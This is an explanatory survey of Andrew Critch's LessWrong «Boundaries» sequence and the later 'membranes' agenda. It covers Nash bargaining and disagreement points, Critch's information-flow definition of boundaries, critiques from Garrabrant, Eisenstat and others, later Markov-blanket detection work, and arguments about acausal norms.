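# Andrew Critch's «Boundaries» sequence and the membranes research agenda

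## What Critch means by a boundary, and why bargaining needs one

In AI safety research, a "boundary" is whatever physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, as skin separates a person from the room. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who heads the company Encultured AI and works part-time at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, introduced this usage in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong between July and December 2022. Critch thinks boundaries are missing from the mathematics that economists and AI researchers use to describe rational agents, and that adding them could help agents reach agreements and help keep people safe from AI. Other researchers, including David "davidad" Dalrymple and Chris Lakin, have since built a research agenda on the idea, often under the name "membranes".

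In the index post, *«Boundaries» Sequence* (2022), Critch planned one post for each of four steps: a missing idea in the foundations of game theory, problems in how effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers) talk to each other, gaps in some approaches to AI alignment, and the implications for existential risk. Part 1 came out on 26 July and Part 2 on 6 August. The third step grew into two posts. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), published on 30 October, defines boundaries mathematically, and Part 3b, published on 14 December, applies the definition to known alignment problems.

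The post on existential risk never appeared. Critch (2022) ended *«Boundaries», Part 3b* with a few ideas for future posts but had not decided which to write next. The LessWrong topic page *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* (2023), which Lakin set up under the username Chipmonk, lists many later posts by other people but no Part 4. So the sequence discusses existential risk, its intended final subject, only in a short passage at the end of Part 1. Critch writes that whether AI causes human extinction is very much a matter of whether certain boundaries hold, namely those of the human body and mind and those around territory and cyberspace.

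### The definition

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, describes a boundary as "a layer of stuff-of-some-kind" between a living system and its environment, and clarifies this with six examples. A membrane separates the inside of a cell from the outside, and skin does the same for a body. A fence separates a family's home from the neighbours. A firewall separates a local network and its users from the rest of the internet. Two social groups that have kept apart for a long time have a boundary between them, and a national border separates a state from other states or from international waters.

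Critch deliberately chose "living system" as a broader term than "agent". He wanted to include a person who isn't behaving in a very goal-directed way and a country whose government disagrees with itself, both of which still have an inside and an outside.

Critch requires a boundary to "carve reality at the joints", so that its location doesn't depend entirely on the opinion of the system inside it. A rule such as a speed limit doesn't count as a boundary, because it constrains drivers without separating any living thing from its surroundings. Norms serve to protect boundaries. In one of Critch's examples, Alex wants to hug his boss in a culture where people don't touch each other without consent. The boss's personal space is the boundary, and asking permission is the protocol for crossing it. In another, Cory has violent thoughts about his friends and follows a norm of not telling them.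 Critch allows two readings of this case, in which the boundary either encloses the violent part of Cory's mind or encloses and protects everyone else.

These cases also show that the line between boundary and norm is blurry. Personal space is wider in some countries than in others, and many stretches of national border exist only because people on both sides act as if they do, while a cell membrane needs no such cooperation. The word "entirely" in Critch's condition allows for all of these, but makes it somewhat vague what the condition excludes. Critch considered calling the sequence "membranes" but kept "boundaries" because it connotes social norms. Lakin often prefers "membranes" because readers kept taking a boundary to be an arbitrary norm.

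The closest existing concept is researcher Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian boundary. His Cartesian frames divide the world into the choices an agent can make and the states its environment can be in. Critch calls the two ideas almost exactly the same, but says his differs in its focus on living systems, described above, and in its flexibility. A Cartesian frame fixes the division between agent and environment, whereas skins stretch, borders move, and both let some things through. Critch thinks Garrabrant's theory could be extended to allow for this. Part 3a replaces the informal description of a boundary with one in terms of information flow.

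Part 1 opens by claiming that most formal descriptions of living rational agents, especially those built on utility theory, leave out boundaries, apart from some recent work on agents embedded in their environments. Jan Kulveit, who also writes on AI alignment, objected in the comments that this ignored a good deal of academic research. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have published dozens if not hundreds of papers on the importance of boundaries for living systems, and the field of autopoiesis studies systems that produce and maintain themselves. Critch agreed about the references. He replied that his claim concerned economics and game theory, which had not adequately taken up such ideas, and that he had never called boundaries a concept "missing from the mind of all of humanity". This is a fair defence of the post's title, but the opening sentence makes a broader claim,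 and Kulveit's objection to that claim is correct.

### Why a bargain needs a fallback

Critch sees a gap in utility theory. Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that better outcomes get higher numbers and a gamble's number is the probability-weighted average of its prizes' numbers. These numbers have no natural zero. The mathematician John Nash noted in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that if u describes someone's preferences, then so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. Temperature scales have the same freedom, which is why zero degrees Celsius and zero degrees Fahrenheit are different temperatures. An agent's preferences therefore don't determine which outcome has a utility of zero.

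This matters because game theory usually can't predict how people will divide things without knowing where zero is. The standard tool is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing their own strategy alone. Suppose two people have 100 to divide. Each writes down a demand, and if the demands add up to no more than 100, both get what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. Every division that uses up the whole 100 is an equilibrium, even 99 to 1, because either person would get less by asking for less and nothing by asking for more.

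Repetition tends to make the problem worse. According to results known as folk theorems, if sufficiently patient players meet repeatedly, almost any pattern of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the others opposed them. Similar results hold when players can talk and make commitments. Critch complains that with so many equilibria, game theorists can say little about what will or should happen.

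Bargaining theory tries to pick one outcome from the many. Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable agreement ought to meet. The parties shouldn't pass up a deal that both would prefer. If their positions are symmetrical they should gain equally. Striking out options they wouldn't have chosen anyway should change nothing, and neither should a change in the units of anyone's utility. Only one rule meets all of these conditions, and it is to choose the feasible agreement that maximises

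(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities the two parties get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are the utilities they get if the talks fail. The pair d = (d₁, d₂) is the disagreement point. Negotiators know each party's half of it as a "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA.

In Nash's formula, the disagreement point d supplies the zero that the utility functions lack. Subtracting it cancels the arbitrary b in each utility function, and the arbitrary a only scales the whole product, which doesn't move the maximum. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the best-known rival to Nash's rule, also measures gains from d, but it gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain.

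In the earlier example of splitting 100, if each person's utility equals the money they get and the first person receives x, the product is (x − d₁)(100 − x − d₂), which is largest at x = (100 + d₁ − d₂)/2. Each person gets their fallback plus half of what is left of the 100 after subtracting both fallbacks.

| Disagreement point | What the deal adds | First person gets | Second person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
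| (0, 0) | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| (20, 0) | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| (−20, 0) | 120 | 40 | 60 |

In the middle case, the first person can earn 20 elsewhere, so they get a larger share. In the last case, the second person has credibly threatened to destroy 20 worth of the first person's property if the talks fail, and would lose nothing by doing so. The two reach a deal and nobody destroys anything, but the threat still moves 10 from the first person to the second. Only the difference between the fallbacks affects the split, so a threat gets the person making it a larger share when carrying it out would hurt the target more than them. If the second person would also lose 20 by carrying out the threat, the disagreement point becomes (−20, −20) and the split goes back to 50 each.

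Nash's 1950 article excludes the last case by assumption. It covers what Nash calls the simpler case, in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This very nearly describes two people with intact boundaries. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations involving threats. Each player first declares what they will do if there is no agreement, and those declarations determine the disagreement point, d. So d is no longer fixed by the situation and depends on how people behave during the talks.

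Critch gives the example of a business negotiation. If it fails in the ordinary way, you go home and mind your own business, but if the other side makes an unacceptable threat, you may go to the police and have them arrested. Your response to what you saw in the negotiation can therefore change what the other side gets outside it.

### Boundaries as the source of the fallback

Critch concludes that a disagreement point needs protection to stay constant. People must have a safe place to walk away to, and for many people that place is home. In the worked example, if the first person's property is protected by a wall the second person can't breach, or by a law the second person won't break, the threat isn't credible, so d stays at (0, 0) and the split stays at 50 each. If the first person also has work worth 20 to do at home, d is (20, 0) and stays there whatever anyone says during the bargaining.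 A secure border protects a state's disagreement point in the same way. On this view, norms such as "mind your own business" and "don't threaten to attack people" make bargaining simpler as well as more pleasant, because they keep everyone's fallback well defined.

To find the fallbacks in a given situation, Critch would ask what protection exists before the talks begin. He would first ask whether there is already a strong physical boundary around each party, in which case each can disengage and use its resources on its own side. If not, he would ask whether a social convention protects the boundary. If there is no convention either, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries from behind a veil of ignorance, that is, before knowing which position each of them would occupy. If so, Critch suggests, they may already have made such an agreement "acausally",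 with each party working out what the other would accept without exchanging messages. A hypothetical agreement requires much more of the parties than a physical boundary does, because it works only on a neighbour who has thought about fairness.

In Part 3b, Critch says he uses boundaries as the reference point for bargaining mainly because both sides can see them. In principle, an observer can find a boundary by measuring how much information passes between two regions, but can only infer preferences from behaviour. Two parties can therefore agree on where a boundary is even if they disagree about how much each of them wants what is inside it.

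In a later comment, Critch extended the argument to agents that merge their utility functions. They must first decide whether to add the functions or multiply them, as Nash does, and how to deal with a partner that has exaggerated its preferences to exploit the merger. Critch counts these as decisions about boundaries, and sees this as a reason to think that handling boundaries is more fundamental than handling utilities.

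Economists already had answers to the problem of the moving disagreement point, but theirs let the ability to do damage affect the outcome. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, gave Nash's 1953 solution a stronger justification and extended it to repeated games with contracts, where threats are much easier to enforce. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, showed that all the earlier solutions coincide when players can pay each other money. Their method splits any such game into a cooperative part, in which the players act as a team, and a competitive part, in which one's gain is the other's loss. In the example above, the cooperative part is worth 50 to each, and the competitive part moves 10 to the person who can do damage, so the result is again 40 and 60.

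Critch granted that the Kalais' solution needs no constant disagreement point, but he was wary of it because it needs transferable utility, which he thought required comparing people's utilities. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that money or a similar resource is enough if the stakes are small enough for utility to be roughly linear in it, which the worked example also assumes. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the stakes aren't small in the games that matter most, such as superintelligences deciding what to do with the resources of the cosmos. Wentworth guessed that a weaker condition would be enough, but hadn't looked into it.

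There was already a way to compute an outcome without a fixed fallback. Boundaries would add a reason to leave certain threats out of the computation. The economists' solutions reward the second person for being dangerous, which may well be how such talks go. Critch wants the fallback to come from existing protections. If the protection is a strong wall, the two approaches give the same result, because the threat was never available. They differ when the only protection is a norm that the second person could break without consequences. In that case "d is (0, 0)" is a recommendation, and it still requires an explanation of why the stronger party would accept it.

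Part 1 gives no axioms about boundaries that determine a unique disagreement point, d, in the way that Nash's conditions determine his split. Critch labels the summary of bargaining theory as uncontroversial, but the step from boundaries to disagreement points as "research ideas". A boundary also leaves some cases unsettled, such as when a trader lowers your fallback by persuading everyone in town to boycott you, without setting foot on your land.

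War is an even harder case because the boundary itself is in dispute. Critch observes that warring states negotiate almost entirely over violations of existing boundaries and which new ones will replace them. A border can't be the fallback in talks about where it should go. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov suggested that bargains might form a hierarchy. When one fails, the parties would escalate to a conflict in which tighter, less comfortable boundaries still hold, and bargain again from there. Nobody in the thread worked this out formally.

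Some boundaries seem to deserve no respect. A software patent keeps competitors from using an idea, and a foreign power may once have drawn a border that divides a people. If lines like these set the disagreement point, whoever profited from drawing them starts every later negotiation from the stronger position in the middle row of the table. Critch's definition partly answers this. A patent arguably carves nothing at the joints, because it separates no living system from its environment. But the definition doesn't help with the border, because Critch lists national borders as boundaries and Part 1 has no test for telling good ones from bad. Even an unjust border keeps threats out of the talks as long as both sides recognise it, which may be enough if a disagreement point only has to be stable, but then we can't also use boundaries to judge which agreements are fair.

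The closest thing to a reply in the later discussion is an exchange below Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023). A commenter argued that violating a boundary is sometimes right, citing a surgeon operating on a patient and the killing of Hitler in 1940. Lakin answered that the patient's consent removes the conflict in the first case. For the second, he wondered whether the theory would need a rule to minimise boundary violations overall, but he disliked how close that came to utilitarianism and left the question open.

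## The mathematical definition and whether it captures agents

Minimising boundary violations requires a way to detect them. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch tries to provide one by defining boundaries in terms of causation and information flow.

### Dividing up the world

Critch starts with W, the complete state of the world at one moment. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. This makes the world a Markov chain, so if you know the present state, the past doesn't help you predict the future. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but doesn't think this makes the concept useless.

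He then divides W into four parts. The viscera, V, are the inside of the living system, and the environment, E, is everything outside both the system and its boundary. The boundary has an active part, A, which the viscera mainly control, and a passive part, P, which the environment mainly controls. We can read A as the system's actions and P as its perceptions. When someone reads a letter aloud, the letter is in E, the pattern of light on the retina is in P, the reader's thoughts are in V, and the reader's lip movements are in A. The four parts account for everything in W without counting anything twice, but they don't have to be separate regions of space.

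If the boundary is perfect, four causal arrows are missing between one time step and the next. The environment has no direct effect on the viscera or on the system's actions (A), and the viscera have no direct effect on the environment or on the system's perceptions (P), so influence comes in through P and goes out through A.

Critch defines a living system by four properties:

1. It is a part of the world.
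2. Its boundary approximately separates its viscera, causally, from the rest of the world.
3. The boundary's state divides into active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry it inward.
4. The boundary and viscera together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all four properties.

Critch calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside statistically independent once you know their values. His version is approximate because real boundaries leak, and directed because it has separate channels in and out.

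### Measuring the leaks

Critch measures leaks with conditional mutual information, which is how much one thing tells you about another beyond what you already knew:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Here H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains when you know Z. The difference is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. With a prime marking the next time step, Critch defines

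Infil = Agg over t of I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfil = Agg over t of I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

where Agg combines the values from all time steps, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest. Infiltration is what the environment tells you about the system's next state that the system's present state doesn't. Exfiltration is the same in the other direction.

Suppose E is a fair coin, independent of V, A and P. If the viscera copy the coin directly, V′ is equally likely to be heads or tails until you see the coin and certain afterwards, so infiltration is 1 bit. If the copy is right three times in four, seeing the coin still leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and infiltration is about 0.19 bits. If the coin affects only P, and the viscera respond to P a step later, infiltration is zero, because the coin doesn't help predict V′ once you know P.

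The zero in the last case depends on how long a time step is. Critch left the resolution of time for future work and didn't consider it crucial. But if a step lasts a second, light from the coin can reach the eye and change the brain within one step. The old value of P doesn't account for that change, so ordinary seeing would count as infiltration.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of harm. If a fatal attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given step, whether it happens carries only about 0.011 bits of information, much less than the harmless three-in-four copy of a coin. The definition therefore needs the property about decision-making to distinguish serious intrusions from trivial ones.

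### Decisions that keep the system going

Critch describes the system's behaviour with a decision rule

r: V × A × P → Δ(V × A)

which takes the present viscera, actions and perceptions and gives a probability for each possible next state of the viscera and actions. (Δ stands for the set of probability distributions.) The rule doesn't have to describe an optimiser. Critch thinks a rule that settles for good-enough options is more realistic.

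The rule's description error measures how badly the rule predicts the system's behaviour. One of Critch's suggested measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, roughly the extra surprise you would feel at the system's true behaviour if you predicted it with r. The error is zero only if r gives the right probabilities whatever the state of E. Since r ignores E, that can happen only if E makes no difference, so zero error implies zero infiltration. With the Kullback–Leibler measure, the error at each step is the infiltration at that step plus the gap between r and the best rule that ignores E. When the viscera copy the coin directly, the best such rule gives heads and tails equal probability, and its error is 1 bit.

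A rule fits well over a period if its total error is small. This requires the boundary to stay mostly intact. It also requires the system to avoid actions that would stop the rule from describing it later, which is what Critch means by self-perpetuation. The idea is deliberately circular, because a system survives as the same decision-maker for as long as its decisions keep the same rule true of it. Critch also defines a matching "situation rule" for the environment, which fits well only if exfiltration is low and the surroundings are hospitable enough for the system to last.

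A rock is a problem for this definition because the rule "stay as you are" describes it very well for a very long time. r can be any function with the right inputs and outputs, so the definition doesn't require r to involve a choice. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Understanding Agency Through Markov Blankets*, one reader used the rock example to argue that having a blanket isn't enough to make something an agent. Another replied that a hammer destroys a rock's boundary but only injures a person. That suggests requiring the rule to survive a range of disturbances, which would exclude most rocks, but Critch's definition has no such requirement.

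### Crossings, violations and deception

Critch uses two single-celled organisms, the paramecia Alex and Bailey, to show that a boundary crossing isn't always a violation. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's rule free to operate, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. A violation is a crossing that doesn't follow the decision rule of the system whose boundary is crossed.

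By this standard, infiltration alone isn't a violation. If Alex's DNA enters Bailey's viscera without first registering in P, infiltration is positive, and the genes that will arrive can't be predicted from Bailey's rule. "In accordance with" must therefore mean something like "because the rule led Bailey to open", which Critch doesn't formalise. Lakin's simpler summary of the theory in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov Blankets* (2023) loses this distinction. It defines boundary violations as exactly infiltration across human Markov blankets, so a welcome exchange of this kind would be a violation in humans.

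Deception raises the opposite problem. Critch doesn't work through it in Part 3a, so the analysis here extends his definitions. Suppose a fraudster emails Dana, pretending to be her bank, and persuades her to move her savings to a "safe" account. The words reach Dana through her eyes, which belong to P, and change her beliefs, which belong to V. She then makes the transfer through A. Nothing has bypassed P, so infiltration can be zero.

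The decision-rule condition doesn't help much. The rule r describes how Dana actually responds to emails, and she trusts ones that look like they come from her bank. The theft therefore follows her rule, just as the DNA exchange followed Bailey's. Self-perpetuation rules out some lies, such as telling Dana that a rotten bridge is safe, because r no longer describes her if she dies. But if she loses her savings and otherwise carries on as before, r can still fit her well.

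Whether brainwashing counts as a boundary violation depends on how we set up the rule r, and Critch leaves that choice open. If Dana's values are part of V, r can include the ways other people's words change them, so it still describes her after a cult converts her. If her values are fixed parameters of r, the old rule describes her badly after the conversion.

To count the fraud as a violation, we would have to compare what Dana did with what she would have done if she had known the truth. That requires a concept such as informed consent, which conditional mutual information doesn't provide. A commenter on Lakin's post also argued that knowing attackers can only come in through perception doesn't help much. The commenter suggested that if your surroundings are superintelligent and don't filter your input to make it safe, the only responsible course might be to take in nothing for a very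 long time. Lakin agreed about the weakness and hoped a later proposal would address it. This gap is serious for AI safety because an AI that talks to people reaches them through perception.

### Garrabrant's objections

Garrabrant said he liked Part 3a more than anything else he had read on LessWrong in the past year. He already knew that treating inside and outside symmetrically, without tracking the direction of influence, was a mistake, and the post showed him how much it mattered. But he disagreed with how Critch divides things up.

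Garrabrant first objected to the split between A and P, because a feature such as skin temperature depends on both blood flow and the weather. He would let the two parts overlap. A would be the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and P would be the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the environment. Critch replied that each feature could be assigned to A if the viscera control it more and to P if the environment does, as measured by the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among joint contributors. Garrabrant accepted that this produces a clean split, but doubted that the categories would be natural, since both sides or neither may seem to control some features. The classification also affects the measurements, since the weather's effect on skin temperature counts as ordinary perception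 if skin temperature is in P and as infiltration if it is in A.

Garrabrant's objection to treating parts of the world as fixed physical nodes turned out to be mostly about terminology. *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022) argues that the world doesn't come already divided into objects. We can point to the atoms that make up Canada, but a meme or an algorithm has no fixed set of atoms. Garrabrant preferred to divide the world's possible states into independent features. Critch replied that he too wanted to include things like social boundaries, which are hard to express in terms of particles. He also suggested clearer terms for the two kinds of division, and Garrabrant agreed completely with the reply.

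Garrabrant also distrusts any theory that takes linear time as given and places agents in it. He thinks time and boundaries are both about some facts making others irrelevant, and expects a better theory of one to change the other. He admitted that this wasn't very practical advice, and that a simple notion of time is better than nothing if it lets you say something interesting. The problem with the length of a time step is one practical reason to take his worry seriously.

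### Can a blanket follow a grasshopper?

In November 2023, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets can't be the boundaries of agents. The argument uses a causal diagram of the physical world with a node for each place at each time. In the example, a grasshopper jumps left or right depending on what it senses. A blanket around the places on the left misses the grasshopper whenever it jumps right, and a blanket around both sides contains a lot that isn't grasshopper.

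Waiting to see which way the grasshopper jumps doesn't help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the whole probability model, defined before anyone learns the values of the variables. We could instead use a diagram with a node for "the grasshopper at time t", wherever it is, but we would have to identify the agent to draw that node, so we wouldn't need a blanket to find it.

John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow. He said a blanket can be any random variable that makes inside and outside independent, such as "the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that is", and not just a set of nodes in a diagram. He then objected to his own answer that we presumably need to know where the agent is to know which variable to use. Demski disagreed, since you can define skin temperature as a variable without knowing where the skin is. But Demski accepted that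 the original argument had needlessly assumed that blankets must fit neatly into a causal model, and he added "Unless they're non-causal" to the post's title.

This helped blankets in general more than it helped Critch's. Critch wants A and P to be causal channels so that we can talk about input and output, and Demski saw no easy way to recover this if the variables aren't connected to a causal diagram. One commenter suggested building a high-level causal model in which interventions match interventions in the physical model. That looks like the right kind of repair, but nobody in the thread worked it out. Critch's mathematics allows V, A, P and E to be complicated functions of the world's state, so they could follow a grasshopper, but it doesn't provide a way to find those functions.

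### Friston, and whether blankets belong to the world

Critch's four-way division closely resembles one in the work of Karl Friston. Friston's free energy principle treats anything that persists as if it were modelling its surroundings and avoiding states that would be surprising for it. Active inference is the account of perception and action that goes with it. After finishing his second draft, Critch discovered a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston with a nearly identical diagram. He found the similarity encouraging, but thought the book was wrong to assume that living systems minimise free energy, for three reasons:

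- Many organisms settle for good enough and don't optimise.
- Organisms can bargain collectively to save energy and spend it on other goals, which a theory of energy minimisers would miss.
- Organisms probably exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, and not because they minimise surprise.

The point about saving energy seems to rest on a misunderstanding. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) explain in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, a statistical quantity, so an organism can minimise it while using plenty of metabolic energy. The disagreement about surprise is also narrower than it looks. For them, a state is unsurprising if it is characteristic of the kind of thing a system is, so a fish out of water is in a surprising state. Critch's decision-makers also persist by staying characteristic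 of themselves, but he measures this by whether a decision rule still describes them.

A more basic criticism is that Friston's approach confuses a model with the world. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real edges of organisms. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets can't show that Friston blankets exist. In an influential simulation of a primordial soup, for example, Friston chose the eight most densely connected nodes as the inside and then computed the blanket around them. The blanket depended on that choice, and on counting only electrochemical interactions between the particles.

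Their example of the knee-jerk reflex shows that a Markov blanket can be a poor match for the boundary of a body. In a causal diagram, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Spinal neurons can fire because the patient's brain tells them to or because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer. If the brain's command is the inside, the neurons' firing is its effect and the hammer tap is another cause of that effect, so the blanket includes the hammer tap even though it comes from outside the patient's body.

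Ramstead and colleagues reply that there is no confusion, because the theory is a scientist's model of systems that themselves behave like models. This may answer the charge about inference, but it doesn't explain where the partition comes from, and they acknowledge that their approach presupposes one.

Critch's formulas avoid the problem with the hammer because they test whether the present environment directly affects the system's next state, without holding fixed the things that both sides cause. The hammer is in E, and the tap arrives through P. But someone still has to decide whether the inside is the patient or the patient plus the doctor. Mutual information also depends on a probability distribution over histories. If the world were deterministic and you knew its starting state exactly, every infiltration would be zero. Critch's boundaries therefore depend more on the observer than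 his talk of carving reality at the joints suggests. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, goes further and treats Markov blankets as redescriptions that become meaningful only after we have identified a living organisation in other ways, such as by how it maintains itself.

### Finding boundaries in data

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) makes progress on blankets that move. It presents an algorithm that labels each observed element, at each moment, as object, boundary or environment. The labels can change, but an element can't go from environment to object without first being boundary. This lets the algorithm track a flame along a burning fuse, even though the flame consists of different material at each moment.

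The algorithm doesn't always find a single answer. For Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of swinging balls, it most often labelled the moving balls as the object. Its next most common solution made the stationary balls the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Because every particle has its own blanket, Beck and Ramstead need an extra principle to choose among them. They pick the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system. They say the results aren't yet reliable for prediction, partly because the algorithm assumes linear dynamics.

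This partly answers Eisenstat, because the labels can follow a moving thing. But the algorithm finds objects of any kind, including flames as well as cells. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the method to product design and notes as a further limitation that the method finds the blanket the data best support, with no guidance about what the blanket should do. An AI meant to respect people would similarly need to find the boundaries of people, whether or not those gave the simplest description of the scene.

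In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) looked for agents specifically, citing Critch's sequence as related work. His program groups variables that share information, tests whether each group has an approximate blanket, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. In simulations, it quickly merged agents that interacted or shared resources. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as solar panels responding to the same sunlight. Zarncke says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data. Merging agents that interact is an especially bad error for this agenda, because those are the agents between which boundaries matter most.

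In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested the blanket condition on simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete and die. He compared the concentration of a chemical in each spot's core with the concentration just outside the spot, using about 96,000 observations. The two shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Taking into account the flow of chemicals across the edge raised this to 0.130 nats, whereas it would have fallen to zero if the flow were a Markov blanket. Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so if you know the flow, learning about one side tells you more about the other. Using the concentrations at the edge instead reduced the shared information from 0.075 to 0.061 nats. A band around the spot about as thick as the spot's radius did separate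 the inside from what lay beyond, but Pearson notes that this would happen in any field with short-range interactions.

This doesn't refute Critch's definition, because Pearson tested whether inside and outside are independent at a single moment, whereas Critch's condition concerns the next time step. Beck and Ramstead point out that a system can have a blanket in its dynamics but not in its long-run statistics, because the two sides share a history. Still, Pearson's result shows that two reasonable choices of what to measure at the same edge can push the answer in opposite directions. Testing Critch's version on the spots would mean checking whether the outside helps predict a spot's next state when its present inside and edge are known.

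## What respecting boundaries is meant to achieve

Being able to detect a boundary doesn't give anyone a reason to respect it. Critch suggested a reason in a short passage of Part 3a, which he labelled as speculation but thought might contain a theorem. He conjectures that when living systems of almost any kind form a colony, standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries tend to emerge. The argument has roughly three premises:

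1. Living systems need their boundaries in order to survive, so nearly all of them would benefit from a rule that protects boundaries.
2. Boundaries are easier than preferences for an outsider to observe, which is also why Critch uses them in bargaining.
3. Strangers who need a common rule tend to settle on one that each of them can recognise and expects the others to recognise. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

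If so, strangers are more likely to agree on rules about boundaries than on rules about anyone's particular preferences. Critch's example is the Belmont Report, the American ethical guidelines for research on human subjects. He thinks of the scientific establishment as a kind of superhuman intelligence, and of the guidelines as instructions for it to respect people's autonomy. But humans wrote the guidelines and run the laboratories, so the example doesn't show that very different agents would converge on the same norm.

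The second premise is weaker than it looks, because observers who choose different variables or time steps may not find the same boundary. An attacker can also use a visible boundary to work out where to attack. So the conjecture depends heavily on the first premise, and a party with nothing to fear from its neighbours gains little from a rule of mutual protection.

### From colonies to civilisations

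Critch extended the idea to distant civilisations in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). He thinks people worry too much about single acausal trades, which are deals parties reach without exchanging messages, and should ask which norms a whole population of these civilisations would endorse. He expects one of those norms to be respect for boundaries, which he defines as approaching a boundary only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side.

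Critch compares the norm of getting someone's consent before entering their home with the norm of copying each season's fashions. Most people find the second shallower, and Critch thinks this is because only the first concerns a boundary, though he defers the argument. The first norm would also require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth, and anyone you allow to influence your beliefs to give you true and helpful ones. This last requirement is more than the mathematics of Part 3a can express.

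Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't discover and obey such norms automatically. A later reviewer on LessWrong found the role of boundaries "somewhat plausible but far from clear" and thought Critch had produced little compelling mathematics to support it. The reviewer added that an agent less threatened by others has less reason to be nice to them, and that humans might not be advanced enough to count among the "others".

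In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch asks how a vast and varied population of civilisations would answer a moral question if they were all trying to give the same answer. He defines stealing as violating another agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. It is easy to explain how a norm against stealing helps a civilisation function, but hard to describe a civilisation that runs on the opposite norm. Critch argues that the civilisations would all notice this asymmetry and expect each other to notice it, so they would settle on "stealing is bad". In the comments, he said the example came from his work on boundaries, when he was looking for ordinary words for pushing and pulling things through them.

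Critch calls this an argument for a "theorem-like" principle, so he still lacks the theorem he hoped for in 2022. He also admits that his definition of stealing largely assumes the conclusion. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, objected that he himself shuts down AI coding agents and takes back their resources all the time. He added that a civilisation of agents serving one superintelligence might do the same and never treat stealing as a moral question. Another commenter thought such norms make sense between parties within a few orders of magnitude of each other in power, but wanted more reason to extend them to grass. Critch replied that the boundaries of grass do matter, but only very little.

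That reply is not very reassuring if a superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above grass. Critch also distinguishes recognising a norm from following it, so the convergence claim could be true without anyone being protected.

A commenter on Part 3a thought that boundaries result from coordination, and that Critch had reversed the order. In the commenter's view, boundaries work so well that people now treat them as ends in themselves, and overusing them makes people lonely. The commenter compared this to getting so used to driving that you never get out of the car. A baby starts without a boundary and acquires one gradually, and two people locked in a tiny closet have to get along without personal space. The commenter would start from the situation and the goal, then ask which boundaries would serve them. If this is right, boundaries can't always supply the fixed disagreement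 point that Critch wants for bargaining, because they are partly what people are bargaining about.

### Effective altruism's boundary problem

In Part 2, Critch argues that many of the problems in effective altruism come from ignoring the boundaries of social systems rather than from a general habit of breaking norms. He discusses eight trends, and at least a dozen effective altruists he knows had remarked on each one.

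Critch defines a job as what a person is responsible for noticing and handling, and credits effective altruism with helping people expand theirs to include problems such as global poverty. But he thinks the movement's early enthusiasm for breaking down boundaries also led some people to stop protecting their private lives from their work, and they burned out. He suggests that people look for work they are good at and that won't harm them if it goes wrong. As their work changes, they may need new socially reinforced limits to protect the parts of their lives it could damage.

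Critch sees the same disregard for boundaries in plans for a "pivotal act", a major unilateral action by one person or institution that makes the world safer. He prefers a "pivotal process", in which many institutions make the world safer and none has full control. People who join AI labs to promote effective altruism often fail to persuade their employers to take on saving the world. He suggests a major reason is that making the whole world safe would feel to a company like overstepping a lot of boundaries, though he says he has no great written sources on these people's frustrations. He has found it easier to persuade people to play a part in a pivotal process.

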